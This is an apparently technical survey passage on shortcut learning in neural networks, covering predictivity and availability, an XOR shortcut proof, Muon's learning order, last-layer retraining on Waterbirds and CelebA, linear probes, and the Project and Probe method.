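Counting boundary pieces works for synthetic features but is hard to apply to photographs. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use two broader terms, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label. Availability covers anything that makes a network use the feature more than its predictivity justifies, such as a larger scale or a simpler relation to the raw input.

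To vary predictivity and availability independently, they drew two numbers for each example, one for the shortcut and one for the more predictive "core" feature. They multiplied each number by its own scale and by a random unit vector with 100 entries, then added the two vectors to form the input. The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9, and the shortcut's was 0.9 or lower. The ratio of the two scales set the shortcut's relative availability.

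Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues measured only the network's excess reliance on it. They gave each classifier a reliance score, which is +1 if its predictions follow the shortcut alone, −1 if they follow the core feature alone and 0 if they follow both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus that of the best linear classifier for the same data.

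An eight-layer network trained on 3,200 examples relied more on the larger feature when both were equally predictive. With a large enough scale ratio, it also relied more on a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and a scale ratio of 64, the bias increased with the number of layers. In a separate comparison, networks with nonlinear activations were more biased than linear ones.

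Linear models showed little bias because Hermann and colleagues' two classes overlap. A single choice of weights therefore gives the lowest loss, and doubling a feature's scale only halves its best weight. This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' result, because in their example many choices of weights separate the training data perfectly, and scale then affects the final linear classifier. Scale also affects it when training stops early.

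Hermann and colleagues derived that, in a wide two-layer ReLU network, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence, where a is the feature's scale and μ is its mean for positive examples, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature wins if its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes the neural tangent kernel regime and relies on several approximations. It shows which feature is preferred, but not by how much, because the two features first differ in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

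The same pattern appeared in images. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was one of the two features. When the circle was four times larger than the square, a ResNet-18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50) was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

Experiments on Waterbirds held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background didn't match fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, cutting away parts of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on those images. Such changes also affected a linear classifier trained on a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50, so the problem also occurs with pretrained networks, although pretraining reduced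 it.

A background may thus win because it covers most of the picture, even if the bird is the better predictor.

### A proof for an XOR signal

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar explain in more detail how a less predictive feature can win. Each input has d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries, y = −x1·x2, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither x1 nor x2 alone gives any information about the label.

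The third entry, x3, is the shortcut, which matches the label with probability 1 − λ. Examples where it matches form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. All other entries are random noise. If λ is 0.05, the shortcut predicts 95% of the labels and the XOR signal predicts 100%.

The network averages the outputs of p hidden units, each of which computes a·max(0, w·x). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both the input weights w and the output weight a on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at every step. Four units would be enough to compute XOR exactly.

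The shortcut has an advantage from the start of training. The average of y·x3 is 1 − 2λ, which is the factor 2α − 1 in Fazla and Hashemi's condition with α = 1 − λ. The averages of y·x1 and y·x2 are both zero, so a unit can pick up the XOR signal only through its nonlinearity. With small random weights, this makes the signal's initial gradient weaker by a factor of about √d.

Training then goes through three phases. In the table, η is the learning rate, θ is the size of the starting weights, and the durations leave out constant factors.

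| Phase | Number of steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each unit's weight on x3 takes the same sign as its output weight a |
| Ib | log log d / η | The weights on x3 grow exponentially until predictions follow x3 on almost every input |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The weights on x3 grow more slowly, and the XOR weights stay small |

In phase Ib, a unit's input and output weights speed up each other's growth, as in the diagonal network. The XOR weights' growth also compounds, but it starts so slowly that they stay close to their starting size during this short phase.

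By phase II, the margin is close to γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, where γ is the average squared weight on x3. In each step, a unit's shortcut weight w3 changes by an amount proportional to

η·w3·(1 − λ − sigmoid(γ)).

As γ rises, sigmoid(γ) approaches 1 and the growth slows. Gradient starvation now slows learning of the XOR weights, because the gradient they receive from majority examples shrinks like e^(−γ). Each minority example still contributes a nearly full-strength gradient, but there are very few of them.

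The main result, Theorem 3.2, shows that after about log d / η steps, with high probability, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for some constant C. These accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as d grows. Earlier work had shown that the same kind of network can learn XOR without a shortcut from about d examples, up to powers of log d. With the shortcut, that many examples are no longer enough, and the network learns the less predictive feature even though it could represent the perfect one.

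The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. At the end of the analysed run, γ is about log log d, so each majority example still pulls with a strength of about 1/log d. If the minority group's share of the data were larger than 1/log d, its combined pull would outweigh the majority's and the shortcut would stop growing. Because λ must tend to zero, the shortcut's disadvantage in predictive strength also disappears as d grows. Shah and colleagues' experiment with 95% and 100% features is better evidence that an easy feature can overcome a sizeable disadvantage. The theorem also does not cover training beyond the analysed run.

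LaBonte and Muthukumar's evidence for a constant λ is only preliminary, but it is more encouraging. The shortcut stops growing when sigmoid(γ) = 1 − λ. For λ = 0.05 this gives γ = 2.94, the same balance as in the earlier calculation for a background-only classifier on Waterbirds. In a simplified model of a single unit that starts at this balance, the XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ and eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, overtaking the shortcut takes about 18 units of time for λ = 0.05, 59 for λ = 0.01 and 404 for λ = 0.001, where one unit is 1/η steps.

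In simulations with 100 inputs, the full network also learned XOR when λ was large enough and eventually classified both groups correctly. Some hidden units specialised in XOR while others kept the shortcut. There is no proof yet for the full network with constant λ.

### Muon and the order of learning

The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser. Muon, introduced in 2024, is now commonly used to train large language models. *AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

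Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, using a running average of its gradients. The singular value decomposition of this average is U·S·Vᵀ, where U and V contain orthogonal directions and the diagonal matrix S contains their strengths. Muon sets every nonzero strength to 1, so the weights move by −η·U·Vᵀ, where η is the learning rate. In practice it uses a fast approximation to the decomposition. For example, if the averaged gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves a hundred times further along the first direction than along the second, whereas Muon moves equally far along both. Kim and colleagues point out that equalising the strengths can also amplify directions that contain mostly noise.

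Muon makes each update orthogonal, which is different from learning orthogonal predictors. It does not constrain the weights that result from many updates, so two hidden units can still end up computing the same feature. For example, the weights of a linear probe for two classes form a matrix with a single row, which has only one singular value. Orthogonalising the update fixes the length of the step but leaves its direction unchanged, so Muon cannot balance the features in the probe. Muon users normally train the classification layer with another optimiser anyway.

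Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon that uses the exact decomposition and no running average. They consider a two-layer linear network trained on squared error from very small weights. The relation between inputs and outputs splits into components, each with a strength s that the network has to reproduce. Under gradient descent, the learned strength σ of a component follows

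dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

Under gradient descent, a component's learned strength σ at first grows at a rate proportional to σ, so strong components grow faster, and learning a component takes time proportional to 1/s, where s is its target strength. Under simplified Muon, σ = t² until it reaches s, so all components grow at the same speed and the weakest is learned first.

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and gradient descent starts both at 0.0001, then by time 2 it has learned 3.98 of the stronger component but only 0.005 of the weaker one. On the same components, simplified Muon has learned 1 of each by time 1, which completes the weaker component, and it finishes the stronger one at time 2. We can compare the order in which the two methods learn the components, but not their times directly, because the time scales differ.

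To test this in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that depended on the digit. The pixel and the digit both predicted the label perfectly in training. They tested a small convolutional network on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel's position corresponded to the wrong digit. With SGD, the network relied on the digit for much longer, and at the end of training it still followed the digit more often than the pixel when the two disagreed. With Muon, the network started using the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often.

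On images without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. Brightness changes the pixel's availability but not its predictivity. A faint pixel is a weaker component than the digit, so SGD learns it late. When the pixel is bright enough to be the stronger component, Muon helps by learning the digit at the same speed as the pixel. Because these are peak accuracies over training, getting the same benefit in practice would require labelled target data to decide when to stop.

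The network trained with SGD learned the handwritten digit first, even though the single pixel needs only a simple boundary. Shah and colleagues' measure of simplicity would not have predicted this. Availability fits the result better, since the digit covers many more pixels.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), who had already derived the equal-speed result for simplified Muon, make the case for Muon in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. They argue that balanced learning helps when some classes or groups are rare, because gradient descent learns the components that matter for those groups last. Kim and colleagues cite their work as evidence that Muon improves performance on minority groups. In one of their tests, 99% of the examples contained a dominant shortcut. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, every optimiser eventually learned that task perfectly, and Muon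 was the fastest. Muon's advantage on that test was therefore speed, though faster learning could also improve minority-group accuracy if training stopped early.

Both sides accept that Muon learns components more evenly, but their experiments differ in which component is weaker. More even learning helps when the robust feature is weaker, as happens when that feature matters mainly for a small group. It does harm when the shortcut is weaker, because gradient descent would have learned the shortcut later.

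## Whether the robust feature is missing or only unused

A network that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the robust feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight in the final layer. Which remedies can work depends on which of these happened. The score along any direction in a frozen embedding is computed from the embedding alone, so no set of directions, orthogonal or not, can recover a feature the embedding lacks.

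In the two-feature example, suppose a network turns x1 and x2 into an embedding and we can change only the final layer. The best accuracy we can reach depends on what the embedding contains:

| Embedding | Best source accuracy | Best target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, 4·x1 + x2 and x1 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| One number, 4·x1 + x2 | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| One number, x1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

A new final layer can recover x2 from the two numbers by subtracting four times x1 from the sum, but nothing can separate the features given only the sum. Until someone refits the final layer, both networks can make identical predictions on every input, so we cannot tell from their predictions alone which kind of network we have.

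### Retraining only the final layer

In 2022, several papers argued that the robust feature is usually present in the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when the same birds were shown against a plain grey background. When they removed every training image with a mismatched background, accuracy dropped to 38.4% with the original backgrounds but stayed at 94% with the grey one. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the shortcut had barely reduced the first network's ability to recognise birds.

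They also found that the network's output for a full image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A mismatched background can therefore outweigh a bird that the network has recognised correctly.

Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains the last layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. The held-out set is small compared with the number of embedding coordinates, so they added an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. They also averaged the weights from ten random balanced subsets. The table compares worst-group accuracy under this method, ordinary training, and Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the worst group's loss. Two of the datasets are text. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the shortcut is the presence of words such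 as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Final layer retrained | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining came close to or beat training on the worst-group loss on every dataset except MultiNLI, although it needs group labels only for the held-out data. It lowered average accuracy by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. The held-out images alone could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

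*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to compare embeddings. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 68.8% worst-group accuracy, and training with the worst-group loss gave 90.6%. Retraining each model's final layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Group-robust training methods did not improve the retrained result by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. These methods had mostly improved how the features were weighted, and the embeddings were about equally good.

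The choice of network and pretraining mattered much more. Across 78 networks on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA, those with higher accuracy on the source distribution also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. ConvNeXt networks, a newer convolutional design, did best, reaching 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Weight decay mainly affected the final layer. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

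Izmailov and colleagues also found that pretrained models can do well on Waterbirds without training their embeddings on it. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% when they fitted only a final layer. For a large ConvNeXt, training on Waterbirds raised the figure only from 94.0% to 94.3%. The ConvNeXt was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. The bird feature was therefore present before training on the biased data began, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether such training would have created it.

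*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) studied changes of domain, such as from photographs to sketches. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on several domains, froze it, and fitted a final layer on labelled images from those domains and the target domain. This procedure beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points and usually came close to training the whole network on every domain. They measured accuracy on each domain, not on the worst group. The same procedure worked less well on a network with only ImageNet pretraining, so training on the source domains had added useful features.

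They concluded that a small amount of target data would be enough to retrain the final layer. Their experiment shows that a good final layer exists for these embeddings, but not that it can be learned from a few labels, because their standard split put 80% of each domain's images in the training set.

### Why retraining works

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the final layer also helped when the held-out data had the same imbalance between groups as the training data. They called this a free lunch because it seemed to require no information about the groups. Hill and colleagues tried to explain the result, but eventually rejected both their first explanation and the claim that it was a free lunch.

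Their first explanation combined neural collapse with the maximum-margin bias. Ordinary training would collapse each class's features onto a mean dominated by its largest group, which would bias the final layer. The features of held-out images would not have collapsed, because the network had never trained on those images. Retraining on them would lead to a maximum-margin classifier, which some theoretical work links to good worst-group accuracy.

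To test for collapse, they compared the spread of the embeddings within classes with the spread between the class means:

NC1 = (1/C) · trace(Σ_within · Σ_between⁺),

where C is the number of classes, the two Σ are covariance matrices and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse means NC1 = 0. The exact calculation for ResNet-50 would take 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the trace with random vectors, which takes about two megabytes. On all four datasets in the table above, NC1 fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its final values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

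*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports a similar pattern on a version of CIFAR-10 with an artificial shortcut. Three measures of neural collapse fell quickly while the network was learning the shortcut, then stalled. The paper attributes the stall to examples that contradict the shortcut. The embeddings of these examples lie away from the rest of their class.

Because collapse is incomplete, it may still be possible to find a second direction in the training embeddings. If the two classes had collapsed completely, every training embedding would sit at one of two points, and a landbird on water would have the same embedding as a landbird on land. No direction could then separate bird from background on the training images.

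The maximum-margin part of the explanation did no better. The smallest margin in each group of the held-out data was only weakly related to that group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53 from only three runs per dataset. In a more direct test, the retrained layer still had not reached the maximum-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps. Neither test contradicts Puli and colleagues, who used the maximum-margin bias to explain how networks first acquire shortcuts.

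Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by that of the majority groups, from 0.05 to 1. They varied it separately in the training data and the held-out data, keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also gave the ordinarily trained network the held-out examples as training data. Retraining gave clear gains only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it hurt when the ratio was lower. The retrained network's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained from the start at the held-out ratio. Averaged over the held-out ratios, the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, about 0.8 on MultiNLI and about 0.75 on CelebA. On the benchmarks' own group ratios, retraining without any rebalancing never beat ordinary training by more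 than the variation between runs.

As in the earlier calculation for a background-only classifier, the best weight on the background at group ratio r is log(1/r), provided the background is independent of the other features given the label. This weight is 3.0 at r = 0.05, 1.6 at r = 0.2 and 0 at r = 1, where the background no longer predicts the label. Retraining at the same ratio minimises the same loss on the same distribution, so the best weight does not change. Equal groups are not always ideal, though, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI dropped as the ratio approached 1.

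The apparently free improvement came from data that were more balanced than they looked. For Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues retrained on part of the validation set, where the groups are more even than in the training set. For the other datasets, they balanced the classes, which also balances the groups to some extent. In CelebA, blond men are 0.9% of the training images, but balancing the blond and non-blond classes raises their share to 2.9%. They also compared retraining with a weak baseline, because their form of class balancing works badly for training whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments.

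Automatic Feature Reweighting, another method that works without group labels, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts thirty times as much as one with p = 0.95. The original network makes most of its mistakes on minority groups, so its errors provide information about group membership, and the weighting raises those groups' influence.

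Last-layer retraining thus depends on an embedding that holds the robust feature and on data that show how far to trust the shortcut. Labelled target examples can also serve as that data. Hill and colleagues' experiments address the data, but not why ordinary training builds both features into the embedding.

### Networks that lose the feature

The case for presence rests largely on pretrained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their experiment without pretraining, with very different results on the two image datasets:

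| Training of the embedding | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Biased data only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

These are worst-group accuracies before and after retraining the final layer. On CelebA, pretraining made little difference. On Waterbirds, a network trained only on the biased data had learned so little about birds that its worst-group accuracy was barely above chance even with a new final layer. The shortcut may not be the cause, because Waterbirds is far smaller than CelebA and may have too few training images for a network to learn bird recognition from scratch, even with balanced backgrounds.

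To isolate the shortcut's effect, one has to compare networks that differ only in the correlation. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, do this by training networks on clean and on biased versions of the same data. Let E_clean and E_biased be their error rates on clean test data, and let E_refit be the error when the biased network's lower layers carry a classifier trained on clean data. Then

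E_biased − E_clean = (E_biased − E_refit) + (E_refit − E_clean).

The first bracket is the damage a new classifier repairs. The second is the damage that remains because the lower layers have lost information about the robust feature, which the paper calls forgetting.

They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers each and moved the boundary between "lower layers" and "classifier" from block to block. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, and a version of CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit blended into one corner of each photograph. They made the shortcut strong by replacing 15 of every 16 clean training images, or 127 of every 128, with versions in which the shortcut matched the label. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the clean and biased parts side by side instead of refitting a finished network. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Shallow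 layers contributed most to encoding the shortcut, and deep layers to forgetting the robust feature. These results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining does not rule out forgetting. The results also suggest that an earlier layer may still hold a feature that the final embedding has lost.

The same decomposition applies to an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues on coloured handwritten digits. A small convolutional network, trained from scratch, sorted the digits into five classes, each with its own typical colour. They then refitted the final layer on images with random colours. A network trained without the colour shortcut reached 94.5% worst-group accuracy, which serves as the clean reference:

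| Training images with the class's typical colour | Before refitting | After refitting | Gap to 94.5% that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 1.9 points |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 2.9 points |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 14.1 points |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 17.2 points |

Up to 95% correlation, nearly all of the damage was in the final layer. Above that, the embedding also got clearly worse, but even at complete correlation it held enough information about the digits for 77% accuracy after refitting, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy before refitting is a poor measure of how much of the feature remains, because it was already zero at 99.5% correlation, when most of the feature was still there.

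Theory so far supports the view that the robust feature is missing. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network that learns the shortcut rapidly while its weights on the robust feature barely change. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* reaches a similar conclusion for a shortcut that almost always matches the label, and notes that no theory yet justifies the assumption behind last-layer retraining. Both analyses start from random weights, so they do not apply to a pretrained network that already recognises birds.

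More recent evidence suggests that the robust feature is present in large pretrained networks. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) examined CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models trained to match images with captions. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 composite images, then compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. For networks of the same design, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained to classify ImageNet. If an embedding is the sum of an object part and a background part, a linear classifier has a good chance of separating them. However, the raw scores overstate the evidence because, as Zaazou and Thomas note, the embeddings of natural images lie in a narrow cone. If any two embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.7, an image's embedding would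 have a similarity of 0.76 with the sum of the embeddings of two unrelated images.

They also left last-layer retraining out of their tests on completely correlated data, reasoning that it fails without minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an embedding on Waterbirds without any minority examples and raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% by retraining the final layer, but their retraining data included minority examples, so the result does not contradict that reasoning. An embedding can still contain the robust feature after training on completely correlated data, but retraining the final layer on data with the same complete correlation cannot determine which feature to use.

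### What a probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is the usual way to test whether an embedding contains the robust feature. The probe's training and test examples must include cases where the shortcut and the robust feature disagree, because otherwise it can score well by using the shortcut. Even on suitable data, a high score shows only that some direction in the embedding predicts the robust feature. The original classifier may give that direction no weight, and training on the biased data may not have helped create it.

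Kirichenko and colleagues checked the last possibility on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. A network trained from scratch on images where the digit and the harder picture were completely correlated had a worst-group accuracy of zero when the harder picture determined the label. For comparison, they trained another network on the 0s and 1s alone, so that it learned nothing from the harder pictures, and then trained a probe to predict the harder picture from its embeddings. The probe's accuracy was 92.5% when the harder picture was a 7 or a 9, 92.1% for a coat or a dress, and 61.4% for a car or a truck.

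A probe on the original network reached 99% for the 7s and 9s, so the network had learned something about them. For clothes and vehicles, the probe did no better than one on the comparison network. Without that comparison, the probe's accuracy of over 90% for coats and dresses would have looked like proof that the original network had learned to recognise them. When the shortcut matched only 99% or 95% of the training labels, the probe on the original network did better than the comparison for every kind of picture.

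Shah and colleagues' swap test left open whether the photograph was missing from the embedding or only unused. For vehicles, the result also suggests that it was largely missing under complete correlation.

A probe can also score low when the feature is present. The probe may have had too few labels, or the embedding may hold the feature in a form that no linear classifier can read. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) describes a third possibility, in which the network detects the robust feature but mixes it with the shortcut just before the embedding. Many image networks compute each coordinate of the embedding by averaging a grid of values, one per image region. In images with a digit above a photograph, Chew and Wang found that single positions in the grid usually responded to only the digit or only the photograph, whereas the averages responded to both.

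In one experiment, researchers replaced each half of an image in turn and measured what share of the change in the network's output came from the half with the photograph, which determined the label. The share was 95.6% for a network trained without the shortcut and 69.9% for one trained with it. Retraining the second network's final layer on balanced data raised its share to only 81.6%. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised it to 85.7%. Replacing the plain average with a trained attention module, which weights each region by its content, raised it to 95.2%.

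A linear layer can sometimes separate mixed coordinates by subtracting one mixture from another, as in the example with 4·x1 + x2 and x1. This requires enough distinct mixtures and enough labelled data to find the right combination, and a penalty that favours few nonzero weights can make that combination harder to find. The attention module also learned from the balanced data, so part of the gain may come from new learning instead of recovery. Even so, a probe on the averaged embedding would have underestimated how much the network had detected one layer earlier.

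## Learning several orthogonal directions: the Project and Probe procedure

Even when an embedding contains both the shortcut and the robust feature, a classifier trained on source data relies mainly on the shortcut. Fitting a second linear classifier to the same embeddings produces the same classifier, because the loss has the same minimum. Requiring the second weight vector to be orthogonal to the first prevents this, and Project and Probe uses this constraint to learn a series of directions on a frozen embedding. An earlier method applied a similar constraint while the network was still training, and its classifiers ended up making identical predictions.

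### The multiverse loss

Littwin and Wolf (2015), in *The Multiverse Loss for Robust Transfer Learning*, wanted embeddings that work better on new classes. They noticed that an ordinary network's embedding separates the classes along only a few directions and leaves most of its dimensions unused. They therefore attached m copies of the final layer to a single network. Each copy has its own weight vector for every class and its own cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. The network trains on the sum of these losses, plus a penalty that pushes each pair of copies' weight vectors for the same class towards orthogonality. The penalty is 0.005 times the absolute dot product of the two vectors. In their experiments, it kept the cosine between these vectors below 0.001.

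The copies still gave the same probabilities. This can happen when the weight vectors differ only along a dimension in which the embeddings do not vary. For example, if every embedding has the form (x, 0), the orthogonal weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give the score x.

Littwin and Wolf proved that the orthogonality penalty favors such dimensions. If the embeddings vary in every dimension, two copies that both reach the lowest loss can differ only by one vector added to every class's weights, which doesn't change the probabilities. When there are more classes than dimensions, adding one vector can make the two copies' weights orthogonal for every class only in special cases. But if the embeddings hardly vary along m − 1 directions, m orthogonal copies can all come close to the lowest loss. The network can therefore satisfy the penalty by making its embeddings vary less in some directions.

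They trained networks on 90 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, then used the embeddings to judge whether two images from the other ten classes belonged to the same class. Accuracy was 78.9% with one copy and 81.6% with six, compared with 80.3% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. But the error on held-out images from the 90 training classes rose from 34.0% to 36.9%. Since the copies agreed with one another, the gain must have come from the changed embedding, not from having several different predictors. *MML* (2019) later used the same loss to fine-tune language models, dropping the less effective classifiers during training.

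### The algorithm

Project and Probe keeps the network frozen, so training cannot flatten the embedding to satisfy the constraint. It also learns the directions in a fixed order, whereas the multiverse loss treats all copies alike. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every source and target example through the pretrained network once and store the embeddings z.
2. Find the direction Π1 whose score Π1·z gives the lowest average loss on the labelled source data.
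3. For i = 2, …, d, find the direction Πi with the lowest average source loss among all directions orthogonal to Π1, …, Πi−1.
4. Compute the d numbers Π1·z, …, Πd·z for each labelled target example, and fit a linear classifier g that predicts the label from them.

Steps 2 and 3 are the "project" stage, which can be written as

Πi = argmin over w of the average source loss L(w·z, y), subject to w·Πj = 0 for all j < i.

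Step 4 is the "probe" stage. With two classes and d = 4, the target classifier has four weights and an offset to fit, whereas an ordinary probe on the full embedding has 1,024 weights and an offset. The source data determine the four directions.

The method needs little compute because the embeddings are stored and all later training involves at most two linear layers. Chen and colleagues completed nearly 30,000 training runs within 24 hours on four standard CPUs.

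### Training the directions together

In the formula, each direction is completed before the next begins, but the code Chen and colleagues published trains all d directions at once. At each step, it computes the d scores for every source example, averages the logistic loss over all of them, and updates the directions with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The learning rate and weight decay are both 0.01, and training lasts 100 steps.

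After each step, the code restores orthogonality with a QR decomposition. This factors the matrix with the directions as columns into Q, whose columns are orthogonal and have length 1, and R, which has zeros below its diagonal. The code then multiplies each column of Q by the matching diagonal entry of R. This leaves the first direction unchanged and removes from each later direction only the part that lies along the earlier ones.

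For example, suppose a gradient step leaves the two directions at (4, 1) and (1, 3). Their dot product is 7 and the squared length of the first is 17, so the second direction's component along the first is 7/17 of (4, 1). Subtracting it from the second leaves about (−0.65, 2.59), which is a multiple of (−1, 4).

This preserves the order of the directions. The loss has a separate term for each direction, and the QR step never changes an earlier direction to suit a later one. Each direction therefore trains as if the later ones did not exist. With plain gradient descent and enough steps, joint training would reach the same directions as the sequential procedure, but with AdamW the match is only approximate. At the sequential solution, the gradient that remains for a later direction points along the earlier ones, so the QR step would completely remove a plain gradient step. AdamW rescales each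 coordinate separately, which changes the direction of the step, so the QR step removes only part of it.

Stopping after 100 steps also limits how far the weights can move. AdamW changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so each weight can change by only about 1. In the two-feature example, the best weights for the first direction are 8 and 2. Starting from zero, training with the published settings would stop at about 0.8 and 0.7, far from the 4:1 ratio. The limit matters less with 1,024 coordinates, where small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the score. Chen and colleagues also tried learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001.

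### The second direction in the two-feature example

With enough source data and training, the first direction in the example is proportional to (4, 1). Only one line in the plane is orthogonal to it, so the constraint alone fixes the second direction up to its sign and length. The source labels settle the sign, giving (−1, 4):

| Predictor | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First direction, 4·x1 + x2 | 98.7% | 67.3% |
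| Second direction, −x1 + 4·x2 | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| Robust feature x2 alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The second direction is mostly the robust feature with some of the shortcut subtracted. The negative weight on x1 comes from the small amount of x2 in the first direction. The dot product of (a, b) with (4, 1) is 4a + b, which can be zero for a nonzero direction only if a and b have opposite signs, so a direction with a positive weight on x2 must have a negative weight on x1. If the first direction had been the pure shortcut (1, 0), the second would have been the pure robust feature (0, 1).

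On source data, subtracting x1 lowers accuracy because x1 predicts the label. The score −x1 + 4·x2 has mean 3y, compared with 4y for 4·x2 alone, so the second direction is about seven points less accurate than the robust feature by itself. On target data x1 is only noise, so subtracting it leaves the mean at 4y and raises the standard deviation from 4 to about 4.03, which lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points.

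### Combining directions instead of choosing one

Chen and colleagues treat the learned directions as a basis, which the probe can combine into a continuous range of decision boundaries. Using the target labels only to choose the best single direction would need fewer labels than setting d weights, but the best direction for a target may lie between the learned ones. An earlier workshop abstract, *Project with Source, Probe with Target*, gives another reason not to commit to one feature in advance. The robust features may be hard to identify, and a shortcut may sometimes be the better predictor.

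The example can illustrate this with one more target, in which the shortcut is reversed, so that x1 = −y + 0.5·e1. This corresponds to the Waterbirds target where every background is misleading. The last column gives the best weights on the first and second directions, scaled to equal length:

| Target | First direction | Second direction | Best combination | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works as in the source | 98.7% | 77.2% | 98.7% | 1 : 0 |
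| Shortcut carries no information | 67.3% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 1 : 4 |
| Shortcut reversed | 9.0% | 89.3% | 98.7% | −15 : 8 |

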